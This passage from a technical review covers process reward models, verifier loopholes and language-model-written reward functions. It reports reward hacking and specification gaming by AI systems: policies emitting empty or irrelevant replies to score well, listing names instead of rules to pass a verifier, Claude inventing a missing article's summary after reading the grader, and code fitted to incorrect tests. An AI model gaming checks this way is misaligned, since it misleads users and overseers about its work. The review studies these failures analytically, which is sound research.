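where both baselines come from other answers to the same question. Unlike in plain GRPO, the advantage can differ within an answer: positive for a good opening and negative for the mistake that follows.

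In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using school-level word problems. Final answers were about equally accurate with either, but step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, left fewer errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. Lightman and colleagues then used a process reward model (PRM) to choose the best of many finished solutions, and it did better than a reward model trained only on final answers. Given 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH collection, a PRM built by Cheng and colleagues picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer and 42.4% for a single answer.

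A process reward model (PRM) is less likely to be exploited when it only chooses among finished answers, because the model that wrote them was not trained to maximize its scores. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write whatever the PRM scores highly. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts. It explains that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that judging whether a step is correct is hard without expensive human labels, and that a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, which then requires retraining it. DeepSeek instead used rule-based checks of the final answer for R1's reasoning tasks.

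### How policies exploit step scores

Cheng and colleagues traced one kind of exploitation to the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Suppose an answer begins with three planning steps, which the PRM scores at 0.9 each, followed by three calculation steps that go wrong and score 0.2, −0.6 and −0.4. The table compares each step's return under the usual sum with its return under PURE, the method Cheng and colleagues propose, leaving out baselines and setting γ to 1.

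| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Planning 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Planning 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Solving 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Solving 2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Solving 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Training on the sum of step scores makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, so a model can learn to plan without ever solving anything. PURE gives the worst step's score to every step up to and including that one, and 0 to the steps after it, so all the steps leading to the mistake become less likely. Using the minimum also keeps returns within the range of a single score. A sum grows with the number of steps, so a model can raise it by writing more of them.

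In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T) and adds up the results as usual. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the worst step in the example gets 88% of the weight.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of process reward model (PRM) scores led to a collapse at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Training on PRM scores alone, but using the minimum instead of the sum, reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for outcome rewards alone. It also needed only about 30% as many steps as outcome rewards to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

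Combining the minimum with verified answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%. Nearly all of this lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. The verified answers also kept training stable, which is a stronger argument for using them than the higher average.

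Using the minimum step score as the reward did not by itself stop the model from gaming the PRM. An answer consisting only of the three planning steps would have a minimum of 0.9, higher than that of a complete, correct solution whose weakest step scored 0.5. At training step 270 of the run with PRM scores alone, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score cannot reflect that no solution follows.

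Other ways of combining step scores led to other tricks. Rahman and colleagues tried the reward

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution, otherwise 0)

A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for its steps. If the policy splits the correct part into 19 small steps without fixing the mistake, it earns 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The policy learned to do this. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several lines.

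Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps had the opposite effect. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a single step containing the entire solution could earn 1, so the model wrote its whole solution as one step.

The third trick was to append an unrelated problem that the model could already solve. The model learned to do this when the PRM's final score was the only reward, with no step scores. The PRM scored the appended problem and gave full marks, while benchmark accuracy fell to nearly zero. The trick stopped working when responses had to contain exactly one marked answer, with no text after it.

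With that rule in place, rewards from the best PRM led to an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on the known answers. This PRM wrote an explanation before judging each step, but the policy's reward was only the PRM's final verdict. The result is therefore stronger evidence for checking a solution step by step than for rewarding each step. Another version also used the step verdicts, ignoring the advantage wherever it disagreed with them. It averaged 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, about three points more than the final verdict alone. Two of those benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer on either adds about 1.1 points to the average.

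*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested the robustness of two families of open process reward models (PRMs). Rewording a solution hardly changed its score, but the PRMs detected faulty logic inconsistently, and each family missed errors that the other caught. When the researchers trained a small language model on competition problems with only PRM scores as the reward, the scores rose close to the maximum while accuracy stayed near zero.

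The two PRMs failed in different ways. One rewarded elaborate but wrong solutions, and rewording these removed much of the gain, which suggests that the policy had learned a style. The other used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution, and the policy learned to write only a single line announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistakes. PURE's use of a minimum has the same weakness.

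Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. This slightly overstates the case, because both PRMs gave considerably lower scores when the numbers in a solution no longer matched the question. The problems were also far too hard for the model being trained, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them correctly.

### A process reward that helped and then hurt

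In these experiments the PRM usually judged short mathematical arguments. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, studied longer tasks, in which a language model edits film trailers with software tools. The tasks included choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The untrained model took an average of 87 turns on the last task, Fine Cut, and between 15 and 22 on the others.

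They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates. The outcome reward scored the finished edit, using the released trailer as a reference where possible and a language model as judge for the more subjective qualities. For the process reward, a different language model judged every turn. The advantage was

A = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

The process advantage compares a turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. One run used only the outcome reward, another kept λ at 0.5 throughout, and a third reduced λ from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30.

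| Training | Fine Cut score | Overall score | Attempts cut off by a limit | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Faded process weight | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model looked at more frames and reasoned longer, which the judge rewarded, but it often used up its budget before delivering an edit. Looking at one more frame can be sensible at almost any single turn, so a judge that scores each turn separately may never penalize it. Experts in the food-and-water grid world made a similar mistake when they rated situations in isolation.

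Fading the process reward's weight kept much of the early benefit. Most of the improvement over the outcome reward alone was on Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, the average scores were nearly equal, at 0.568 with fading and 0.559 without any process reward. A possible reason, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that attempts at Fine Cut mixed good and bad turns much more than attempts at the shorter tasks did, and an outcome reward gives all turns in an attempt the same credit.

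The fading schedule might perform worse on a new task, because the researchers chose it after seeing when the fixed weight began to fail on this one. They also tested each trained model four times, which measures variation between tests but not between training runs.

Making the feedback even denser did not help. In two further runs, the model learned to imitate, token by token, a copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy could see reference answers, the model's overall score was 0.277, slightly below that of the untrained model. When the copy instead received suggestions for each turn, the model's score was 0.044.

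### Tying step rewards to verified outcomes

*VeriGate* limits the influence of step scores according to the answers to each problem, rather than over time as fading does. If a group of answers contains both correct and incorrect ones, training uses ordinary GRPO with the verifier's rewards. The PRM supplies the advantages only if every answer in the group is wrong. To compute a step's advantage, the method sums the PRM's scores from that step onward, subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group, and divides the result by their standard deviation.

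Across six mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 24.8% under GRPO to 27.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for one with 7 billion. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. More than half of the 12% comes from a 30-problem test, on which the larger model solved three problems instead of two.

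The gate seems to matter most. The smaller model averaged 10.0% accuracy when trained on the product of a solution's step scores, with no verifier. Applying the same reward only to groups in which every answer failed raised the average to 26.7%, close to the full method's 27.8%.

VeriGate's summing of scores creates a bias like the one Cheng and colleagues found. Suppose all answers in a group have five steps and every step scores 0.8. The sums from each step onward are 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, so the first step gets an advantage of about +1.4 and the last about −1.4, although the PRM rated them equally. Similarly, a PRM that overrates every step by the same amount adds more to the early sums than to the late ones. The paper's proof does not cover this error, because it shows only that adding the same amount to all the sums changes nothing. The gate prevents such errors from affecting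 problems that the model sometimes solves. They can still affect the rest, which made up 46% of the MATH problems for the smaller model at the start of training.

Another approach learns the step rewards from verified successes and failures, with no separate PRM. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, add a bonus to the outcome reward at every step:

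reward = outcome reward + λ · clip(log(w⁺ / w⁻), −β, β)

Here w⁺ is the share of successful attempts that took this action in this state at this point, and w⁻ is the share of failed attempts that did. If 60% of successes and 20% of failures include the action, the logarithm is about 1.1. The bonus is negative for actions more common in failures and is lowest, at −λβ, for actions that no successful attempt has included.

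Tsao and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent on the path of an earlier success can then copy the rest of it. Each copied step earns a bonus of at least −λβ, while a step off every known successful path earns exactly −λβ, so the agent never gains by leaving a successful path. If results are partly random, the guarantee no longer holds, because a risky action that happened to work in the recorded attempts can earn too large a bonus. Like ADOPS, the bonus uses evidence from the particular task, so it does not contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved.

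Real robots have too many possible states to count, so a classifier learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones and provides the ratio. In simulation, a 3.3-billion-parameter robot-control model trained with this method reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, the method exceeded 80% success on three tasks, including two where the outcome reward alone brought no improvement.

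Tsao and colleagues experimented only with robots and left language models to future work. A model that writes a single answer meets the theorem's main condition, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. But long answers rarely repeat each other word for word, so exact counts would be nearly useless. Like a PRM, the classifier would have to judge text it had never seen, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

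### Outcome rewards that a model can game

A verifier is harder to fool with style, but it can still check the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The verifier checked only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

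To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 nano gave answers that passed only the first test on 368 of 1,000 tasks, compared with 83 for GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort and 4 for GPT-5. Some of these answers were lists written in the form of a rule, such as one defining an eastbound train as a train that has any of several named cars.

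No model that the researchers classed as trained without verifiable rewards did this, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with such rewards. The comparison is weaker than it appears because they had to presume how developers had trained the closed models, and because two open models, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, gave no such answers despite training with verifiable rewards. A later version of the 32B model, which had more of this training, gave such answers 13 times.

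Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with rewards from the original verifier and once with rewards from the test with renamed trains. In the first run, the model scored about the same on both tests until about step 250, when it began to score higher on the original verifier than on the stricter test. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run it stayed near zero. Each condition had only one run, but the verifier was the only difference between them.

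The false rules were concentrated in the harder tasks, possibly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. A list of names that passes the verifier gets a much larger advantage when every honest attempt in the group fails than when honest rules also pass. A verifier with a loophole therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve.

Other outcome rewards have failed in similar ways. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers, which requires no answer key. After 150 steps, training collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In one run by Cheng and colleagues that combined a verifier with double-weighted PRM scores, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that ended with the correct answer. The verifier accepted them, the PRM did not penalize them, and training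 collapsed within five updates.

### Gaming beyond the training tasks

Gaming during training matters more if it carries over to other tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring program checks only that every item has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then made up a summary of the missing article. In other settings, a model can record an invalid sale to meet its quota, or write code that satisfies an incorrect test.

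Every leading model in the study gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. The models are from 2025, so these rates do not describe current systems.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, one model was made by training the other with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained model gamed the settings more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This is consistent with models learning this behavior from training tasks, which commonly include programming.

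Ability may explain part of the difference, because some of the models without this training could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. The pairs also differed in other ways. For example, the later model in the OLMo pair had also been trained on preferences. The comparison shows what happens after this kind of training as developers carry it out, but it can't separate the effect of gameable rewards from that of greater skill.

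All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed the settings more often at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them and the trend reversed in at least one setting for every model. Letting a model give up on an impossible task, or telling it not to use a particular loophole, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

Two of the settings bear on whether models pursue high scores for their own sake, known as *reward-seeking*. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. In the other, it chooses between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless action without one. The first was among the settings that models gamed most often. A model that chooses the wrong answer may want the points, or it may take the information about the grader as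 a hint about what the user wants. This evidence therefore does not settle Turner's argument that training on rewards need not produce an agent that wants them.

### Why step rewards fail sooner

The combination lock helps explain how reward density affects gaming. A model must by chance produce a complete answer that passes a verifier for the wrong reason before training can reinforce the trick. A flawed step reward can reinforce each small move towards a trick, such as one more line of planning or one more tool call. Dense rewards can therefore help a model learn loopholes faster for the same reason that they help it learn tasks faster.

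The timing in these experiments is consistent with this. Summed step scores caused a collapse by step 25, and the policy that learned to write one empty sentence did so within 100 steps. The gap on the train tasks opened later, at about step 250. The models, tasks and settings all differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The density of a reward does not determine whether it has a loophole. Helff and colleagues removed a loophole in their reward without adding step rewards. They renamed the trains before checking the rule, so a list of train names no longer earned the reward.

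## How language models write reward functions

People wrote most of the reward functions described so far, or labelled the data used to learn them. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models for this work, mostly for simulated robots. A model can write the reward function as code, which the training program then runs without calling the model again. It can instead score the agent's behaviour during training. Or it can supply only a potential, which potential-based shaping turns into extra rewards added to a task reward written by people.

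*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates models that return reward values from models that write reward code. People can read the code, and running it takes less compute than querying a model, which matters because a training run may need millions of rewards. A model that scores behaviour directly can judge qualities that nobody knows how to program.

### Scoring behaviour directly

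*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function. The prompt contained a description of the game, the user's goal, a written account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the goal. The reward was 1 if GPT-3 answered yes and 0 if it answered no.

In the longest of their three games, two agents negotiate over books, hats and balls. A user who wants a stubborn negotiator supplies three example negotiations, each labelled yes or no with a short explanation. The researchers defined stubbornness as repeating the same proposal but did not give GPT-3 this definition. Averaged over four negotiating styles, GPT-3 labelled 90% of attempts correctly, compared with 50% for a small network trained on the same examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels showed the intended style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for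 agents trained on the true reward.

Ten people then chose their own styles and explained three examples each. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the same examples with the answers reversed. The second group was a weak baseline because its agents had learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had an early version of GPT-4 write reward code and improve it over several rounds:

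1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a short task description, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Each returns the total reward and the value of every component.
3. PPO trains one policy on each candidate.
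4. A separate *fitness function* scores each trained policy.
5. A program turns the training record of the best candidate into text, called a *reward reflection*. It lists the fitness score and the value of each reward component at intervals during training.
6. GPT-4 receives the best candidate and its reflection, and writes 16 new versions. The prompt advises it to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changed during training, and to rescale any that dwarfs the others.

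Writing many candidates at once also protects against code that doesn't run. If half of all candidates crash, the chance that all 16 do is 1 in 65,536. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of 16 and repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 candidates per task.

In one task, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target angle. An early version of the reward added the distance between the fingertips and the object, which rewarded the hand for staying away. A revision replaced this with exp(−10 × distance), which is 1 at contact and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

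Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They compared its rewards with the benchmarks' own dense rewards, written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed these on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. That figure of 83% appears to include ties, because it matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which Eureka did at least as well. Without the reflections, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

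The comparison used PPO settings that worked well with the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka also had an advantage, because its search chose among hundreds of candidates using the same algorithm and fitness function as the final test. A reward tuned to one algorithm may do badly with another, as the food-and-water grid world showed.

### Who supplies the fitness function

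Eureka's fitness functions came with the benchmarks, not from GPT-4, so people had already defined success for all 29 tasks. For opening a cabinet, the fitness is 1 if the door has moved more than 0.39 units and 0 otherwise. For balancing a pole, it is how long the pole stays up. Eureka searches for a reward that is easy to learn from and leads to a high fitness score, so if the fitness function is wrong, the search optimises the wrong thing.

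The official description and fitness function of one benchmark task, DoorCloseInward, appear to conflict. The described task is to open a closed door, but the fitness function returns 1 when the door-handle distance is below 0.5, which presumably means the door is shut. The search would therefore keep rewards that shut the door, regardless of the description.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not fully match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic reflections with a person's comments on how a humanoid robot ran. The resulting robot ran somewhat slower than the one from the ordinary search, but its gait was steadier and looked safer, and a large majority of the 20 students who compared videos preferred it.

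Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to design rewards without a human-written fitness function. In their method, LEARN-Opt, a language model reads a description of the robot and the task, then writes both the rewards and the measures of success. The method selects the best candidate in each round by a vote across three sets of measures. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, the best of ten searches beat the simulator's own reward on three of five tasks. The average search did worse than that reward on all five, as did the average search with a smaller version of Eureka. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten using measures they had written themselves, so someone without such measures could not make the same choice.

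### Feedback from people and from recorded attempts

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied on a person instead of a fitness function. GPT-4 received an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", a summary of the environment written as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. In one version, it also saw an expert's reward code for the most similar task in a library. It then wrote a dense reward, often with separate stages for approaching, grasping and lifting an object. *DrS* (2024), which describes a method for learning rewards from related tasks, notes that this approach needs the task's source code as well as the library.

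On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards trained policies at least about as well as expert-written rewards. The researchers had again tuned the training settings to the experts' rewards. On the door-opening task, the generated code did better partly because it omitted the last stage of the expert's reward, which was to steady the door. The policy had less to learn and still counted as successful. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether steadying the door was part of the goal or only an expert's preference.

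After training, a user can watch a video and describe what went wrong. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it lay the wrong way up. After a comment that the torso should face the other way, the language model wrote new code and the robot lay down as intended. In a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% if the first draft of the code drew on an expert's example. The improvement was smaller without the example. The researchers gave the comments themselves, but they looked only at the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would.

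Training a policy to test every revision is expensive. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, introduced CARD, which first checks a revised reward on recorded attempts. Ideally, every successful attempt should have a higher average reward per step than every failed one:

lowest average among successes > highest average among failures

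CARD accepts a reward if enough of the comparisons are correct, using a threshold of 0.8. Otherwise, it skips training and reports the wrongly ranked attempts to the language model. This check resembles the trajectory alignment coefficient but uses the simulator's success test instead of a person's ranking.

CARD compares average reward per step because successful attempts often end early, which gives failed ones more time to collect rewards. But the learning algorithm maximises the sum. Suppose a successful attempt earns a total of 5 over 50 steps and an attempt that hovers near the goal earns 8 over 200 steps. The averages are 0.1 and 0.04, so the reward function passes CARD's check. Without discounting, however, the best policy is to hover, so the check would miss the same flaw that kept the key robot waiting beside its hook.

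CARD used a later version of GPT-4 to write rewards for 12 robot-arm tasks. These rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written ones on 10 of the tasks, and were clearly better on three. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. On two tasks, performance fell considerably after a third round of revision, perhaps because the language model had changed a reward that already worked.

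### Specifying how a task is done

Success tests usually don't specify how the agent should do the task. Two methods from 2026 address this. One changes what the reward can depend on, and the other has a model watch the result.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, studied agents that first choose a subtask, such as fetching an apple, and then choose the actions to complete it. Suppose a user wants the agent to alternate between apples and eggs. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record what the agent fetched last, no such reward can express the request. Their method has a language model write two functions:

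- a high-level reward that depends on the previous subtask, the state and the next subtask
- a low-level reward that depends on the state, the current subtask and the action

People still supply the rewards for completing the task and its subtasks, and the language model writes only the additional rewards for the user's preferences. The search does not use a fitness function. The method discards code that fails to run and policies that no longer complete the task well enough.

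The experiments used GPT-4o in three simulated settings and compared these rewards with ordinary ones written by the same model. The table gives the share of rewards that produced the best possible behaviour, among those under which the agent still completed the task.

| Setting | Ordinary rewards | Two-level rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
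| Making a salad | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people also watched videos from two of the settings. In the salad setting, they gave the agent with two-level rewards 4.47 out of 5 for following the requested chopping order, and the agent with ordinary rewards 1.70.

In the first two settings, the ordinary rewards could not express the whole request, so much of the difference comes from missing information. Adding the previous and current subtasks to the state would supply it. The salad result is more informative, because an ordinary reward could express the chopping order. Only one of the model's attempts expressed it, because the code had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping.

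*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for behaviours that are easier to recognise than to program, such as a four-legged robot creeping like a spider. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reward, PPO trains a policy on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compares videos of the policy with the request and describes the differences. ROOT stores the code, results and descriptions in a tree, where each branch is a revision of an earlier reward. Before each new attempt, one instance of the language model proposes a change, another criticises it, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise. If a revision makes the behaviour worse, the search can therefore return to an earlier reward that partly worked.

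ROOT came first or second on all seven locomotion tasks in a comparison with Eureka, Text2Reward, CARD and two other methods, all using the same language model. The researchers measured performance from the simulator's data, for example by checking which feet touched the ground together. People who compared videos of three tasks preferred ROOT's policies in 51% to 63% of comparisons. A policy trained in simulation also kept its trotting gait on a physical robot.

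The records of past attempts seem to matter most. Removing them lowered average accuracy on three tasks from 51% to 11%, and removing the video comments as well lowered it to 2%. These figures come from one selected policy per method and task, so they don't show how much results would vary if the researchers repeated the search.

A panel of three other video models gave ROOT an average score of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, compared with 3.56 for the best alternative. But the panel also gave a different method 3.94 for trotting, even though that method's accuracy on the gait was 0%. Sadikoglu and colleagues therefore warn that such scores alone cannot establish correct coordination. ROOT's search relies on comments from a similar kind of model, so it may overlook similar mistakes.

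### Letting the model supply only the potential

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, limit the harm that a model's mistakes can do. Their agent keeps a sparse task reward written by people. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, sees pairs of camera images and says which is closer to the goal. A small network learns a score r(s) from these answers, and the potential is

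Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)), or 0 if s is a final state

Using the score as a potential is safer than using it as a reward, as the key robot example shows. Suppose the model wrongly gives 0.9 to standing beside the hook and 0.1 to every other position, and γ is 1. If the robot received these scores as rewards, waiting at the hook for 160 steps would earn 144, far more than it could earn by delivering the key. If the scores are potentials, the robot gains 0.8 on reaching the hook, nothing while waiting there, and loses 0.8 on leaving. With a final potential of 0, the shaping rewards in every attempt sum to −0.1 whatever the robot does, so delivering the key still earns 1 more than not delivering it.

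This allowed Müller and Kudenko to use small, cheap models. On seven robot-arm tasks, the models answered correctly 48% to 75% of the time, while always choosing the second image would have been correct 49.5% of the time. The robots still learned faster with the shaped reward than with the sparse reward on every task, though only slightly faster on the two where the answers were no better than chance. Adding the learned score directly to the sparse reward worked about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others.

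Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. When most answers were wrong, agents tended to start more slowly than those with only the sparse reward. But even when every answer was wrong, they eventually did better. The researchers suggest that the shaping may have made exploration more efficient even while it pointed away from the goal.

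The protection doesn't cover learning speed, and progress was slower and less reliable in the more complicated kitchen tasks. The method also needs a correct task reward to start from. A success test is easy to write for a microwave door but not for creeping like a spider, so this approach could not replace ROOT.

### The argument that language models reduce misspecification

Supporters of these methods argue that language models know what people usually mean, can test more rewards than a person can, can turn complaints into revised code, and write rewards that people can read. Experiments have tested some of these claims much more thoroughly than others. The results depend heavily on what each search uses to judge a reward.

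| Method | What guides the search | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Fitness function | The benchmark's designers |
| Text2Reward | Comments on videos | The user |
| CARD | Success or failure of recorded attempts | The simulator's success test |
| Two-level rewards | Completion of the task and subtasks | Task rewards written by people |
| ROOT | Comments on videos | A video-language model |

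**Knowledge of what people mean.** Kwon and colleagues argue that training on vast amounts of text gives a model common-sense expectations about human behaviour. Their negotiation results support this for goals that a user describes or illustrates. GPT-3 also recalled the definitions of three standard game-theory concepts of a good outcome, and part of a fourth. But misspecification often comes from requirements that nobody mentions, such as leaving the kitchen undamaged while fetching a key. None of these experiments systematically tested whether a model would add such requirements unprompted, though the robot that lay down the wrong way up shows that a model can miss an obvious one.

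**Testing more candidates.** The experts in the food-and-water study tried about four reward functions each, while Eureka tried 400 per task. Its rewards improved from round to round, and two rounds of revision worked better than writing the same total number of reward functions as first drafts. This is good evidence that search finds rewards with higher fitness scores, but not that the fitness function matches the true objective. If it doesn't match, a larger search may produce worse results on the true objective, as eventually happens when a flawed reward model is used to choose the best of many answers.

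**Turning human feedback into code.** This evidence is directly relevant to misspecification, because people judged behaviour that no fitness function described. But it is limited, coming mainly from one running robot, one robot lying down and one stacking task, and the researchers wrote the comments themselves in the last two. In addition, people can only criticise behaviour that appears in the videos.

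People can read the reward code that language models write, but no experiment covered here measured whether they find its faults. In the study of the trajectory alignment coefficient, practitioners who didn't have this metric picked the worse of two reward functions about a third of the time. Reading may be even harder when a good reward looks unfamiliar, and some of Eureka's best rewards were negatively correlated with the human-written ones.

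The code for turning an object, which Ma and colleagues print to illustrate Eureka's improvements, shows both the value and the difficulty of reading it. One revision added a penalty for spinning too fast, which applies when the speed v is above 0.5:

penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5(v − 0.5))

The penalty is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5, so it nearly vanishes when the object spins fast. This mistake isn't apparent from the component's name, "angular velocity penalty", but anyone who works through the formula can find it. It would be much harder to see in the weights of a neural network.

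## What misspecification remains when a language model writes the reward

Reward code from a language model can fail to teach a task with a correctly defined goal, or it can teach the wrong goal. Most experiments measure the first kind of failure, because a simulator's success test detects it automatically. Testing and revision can remove many of these failures. Mistakes about the goal are harder to fix, because that often requires information missing from both the model and the test.

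### Repairing faulty shaping rewards

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write shaping rewards for nine grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. The task gives a reward only for reaching the goal. Haiku read a description of the task and wrote a Python function that added more rewards, and PPO then trained an agent for 3,000 episodes.

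A second version ran a trial of 500 episodes before the full training. A program reported the agent's success rate and average reward to Haiku, with a warning if the numbers matched a known type of failure. Haiku could then rewrite the reward function up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for five of the tasks.

| Task | Task reward alone | Haiku's first draft | Haiku's revised reward | Shaping written by people |
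|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

First drafts averaged 58.3% on DoorKey-8×8, with a standard deviation of 47 points. That is close to the largest possible for that average, so most drafts must have either nearly solved the task or almost completely failed. The difference came from the code, since the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when Wang and colleagues retrained agents on a single draft with ten random seeds.

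On LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap, the first drafts did much worse than no shaping. Shaping written by people didn't help there either, and on FourRooms every kind of shaping lowered the success rate. PPO reached the goal fairly often in these two tasks without shaping, so shaping probably had less to add and could still distort the agent's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues call one common mistake *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of attempts.

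Circling earned more reward than reaching the goal, for the same reason that the key robot stayed beside its hook. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiment, and three of every four steps going forward, circling for 500 steps earns a discounted return of about 1.49, while reaching a goal worth 1 at step 50 earns about 1.20.

Haiku's code also sometimes mixed up the numbers that stand for actions, or used information that the simulator did not provide. These errors disappeared from the accepted code once the prompt described the simulator's interface completely. More rarely, Haiku wrote a bonus too small to have any effect.

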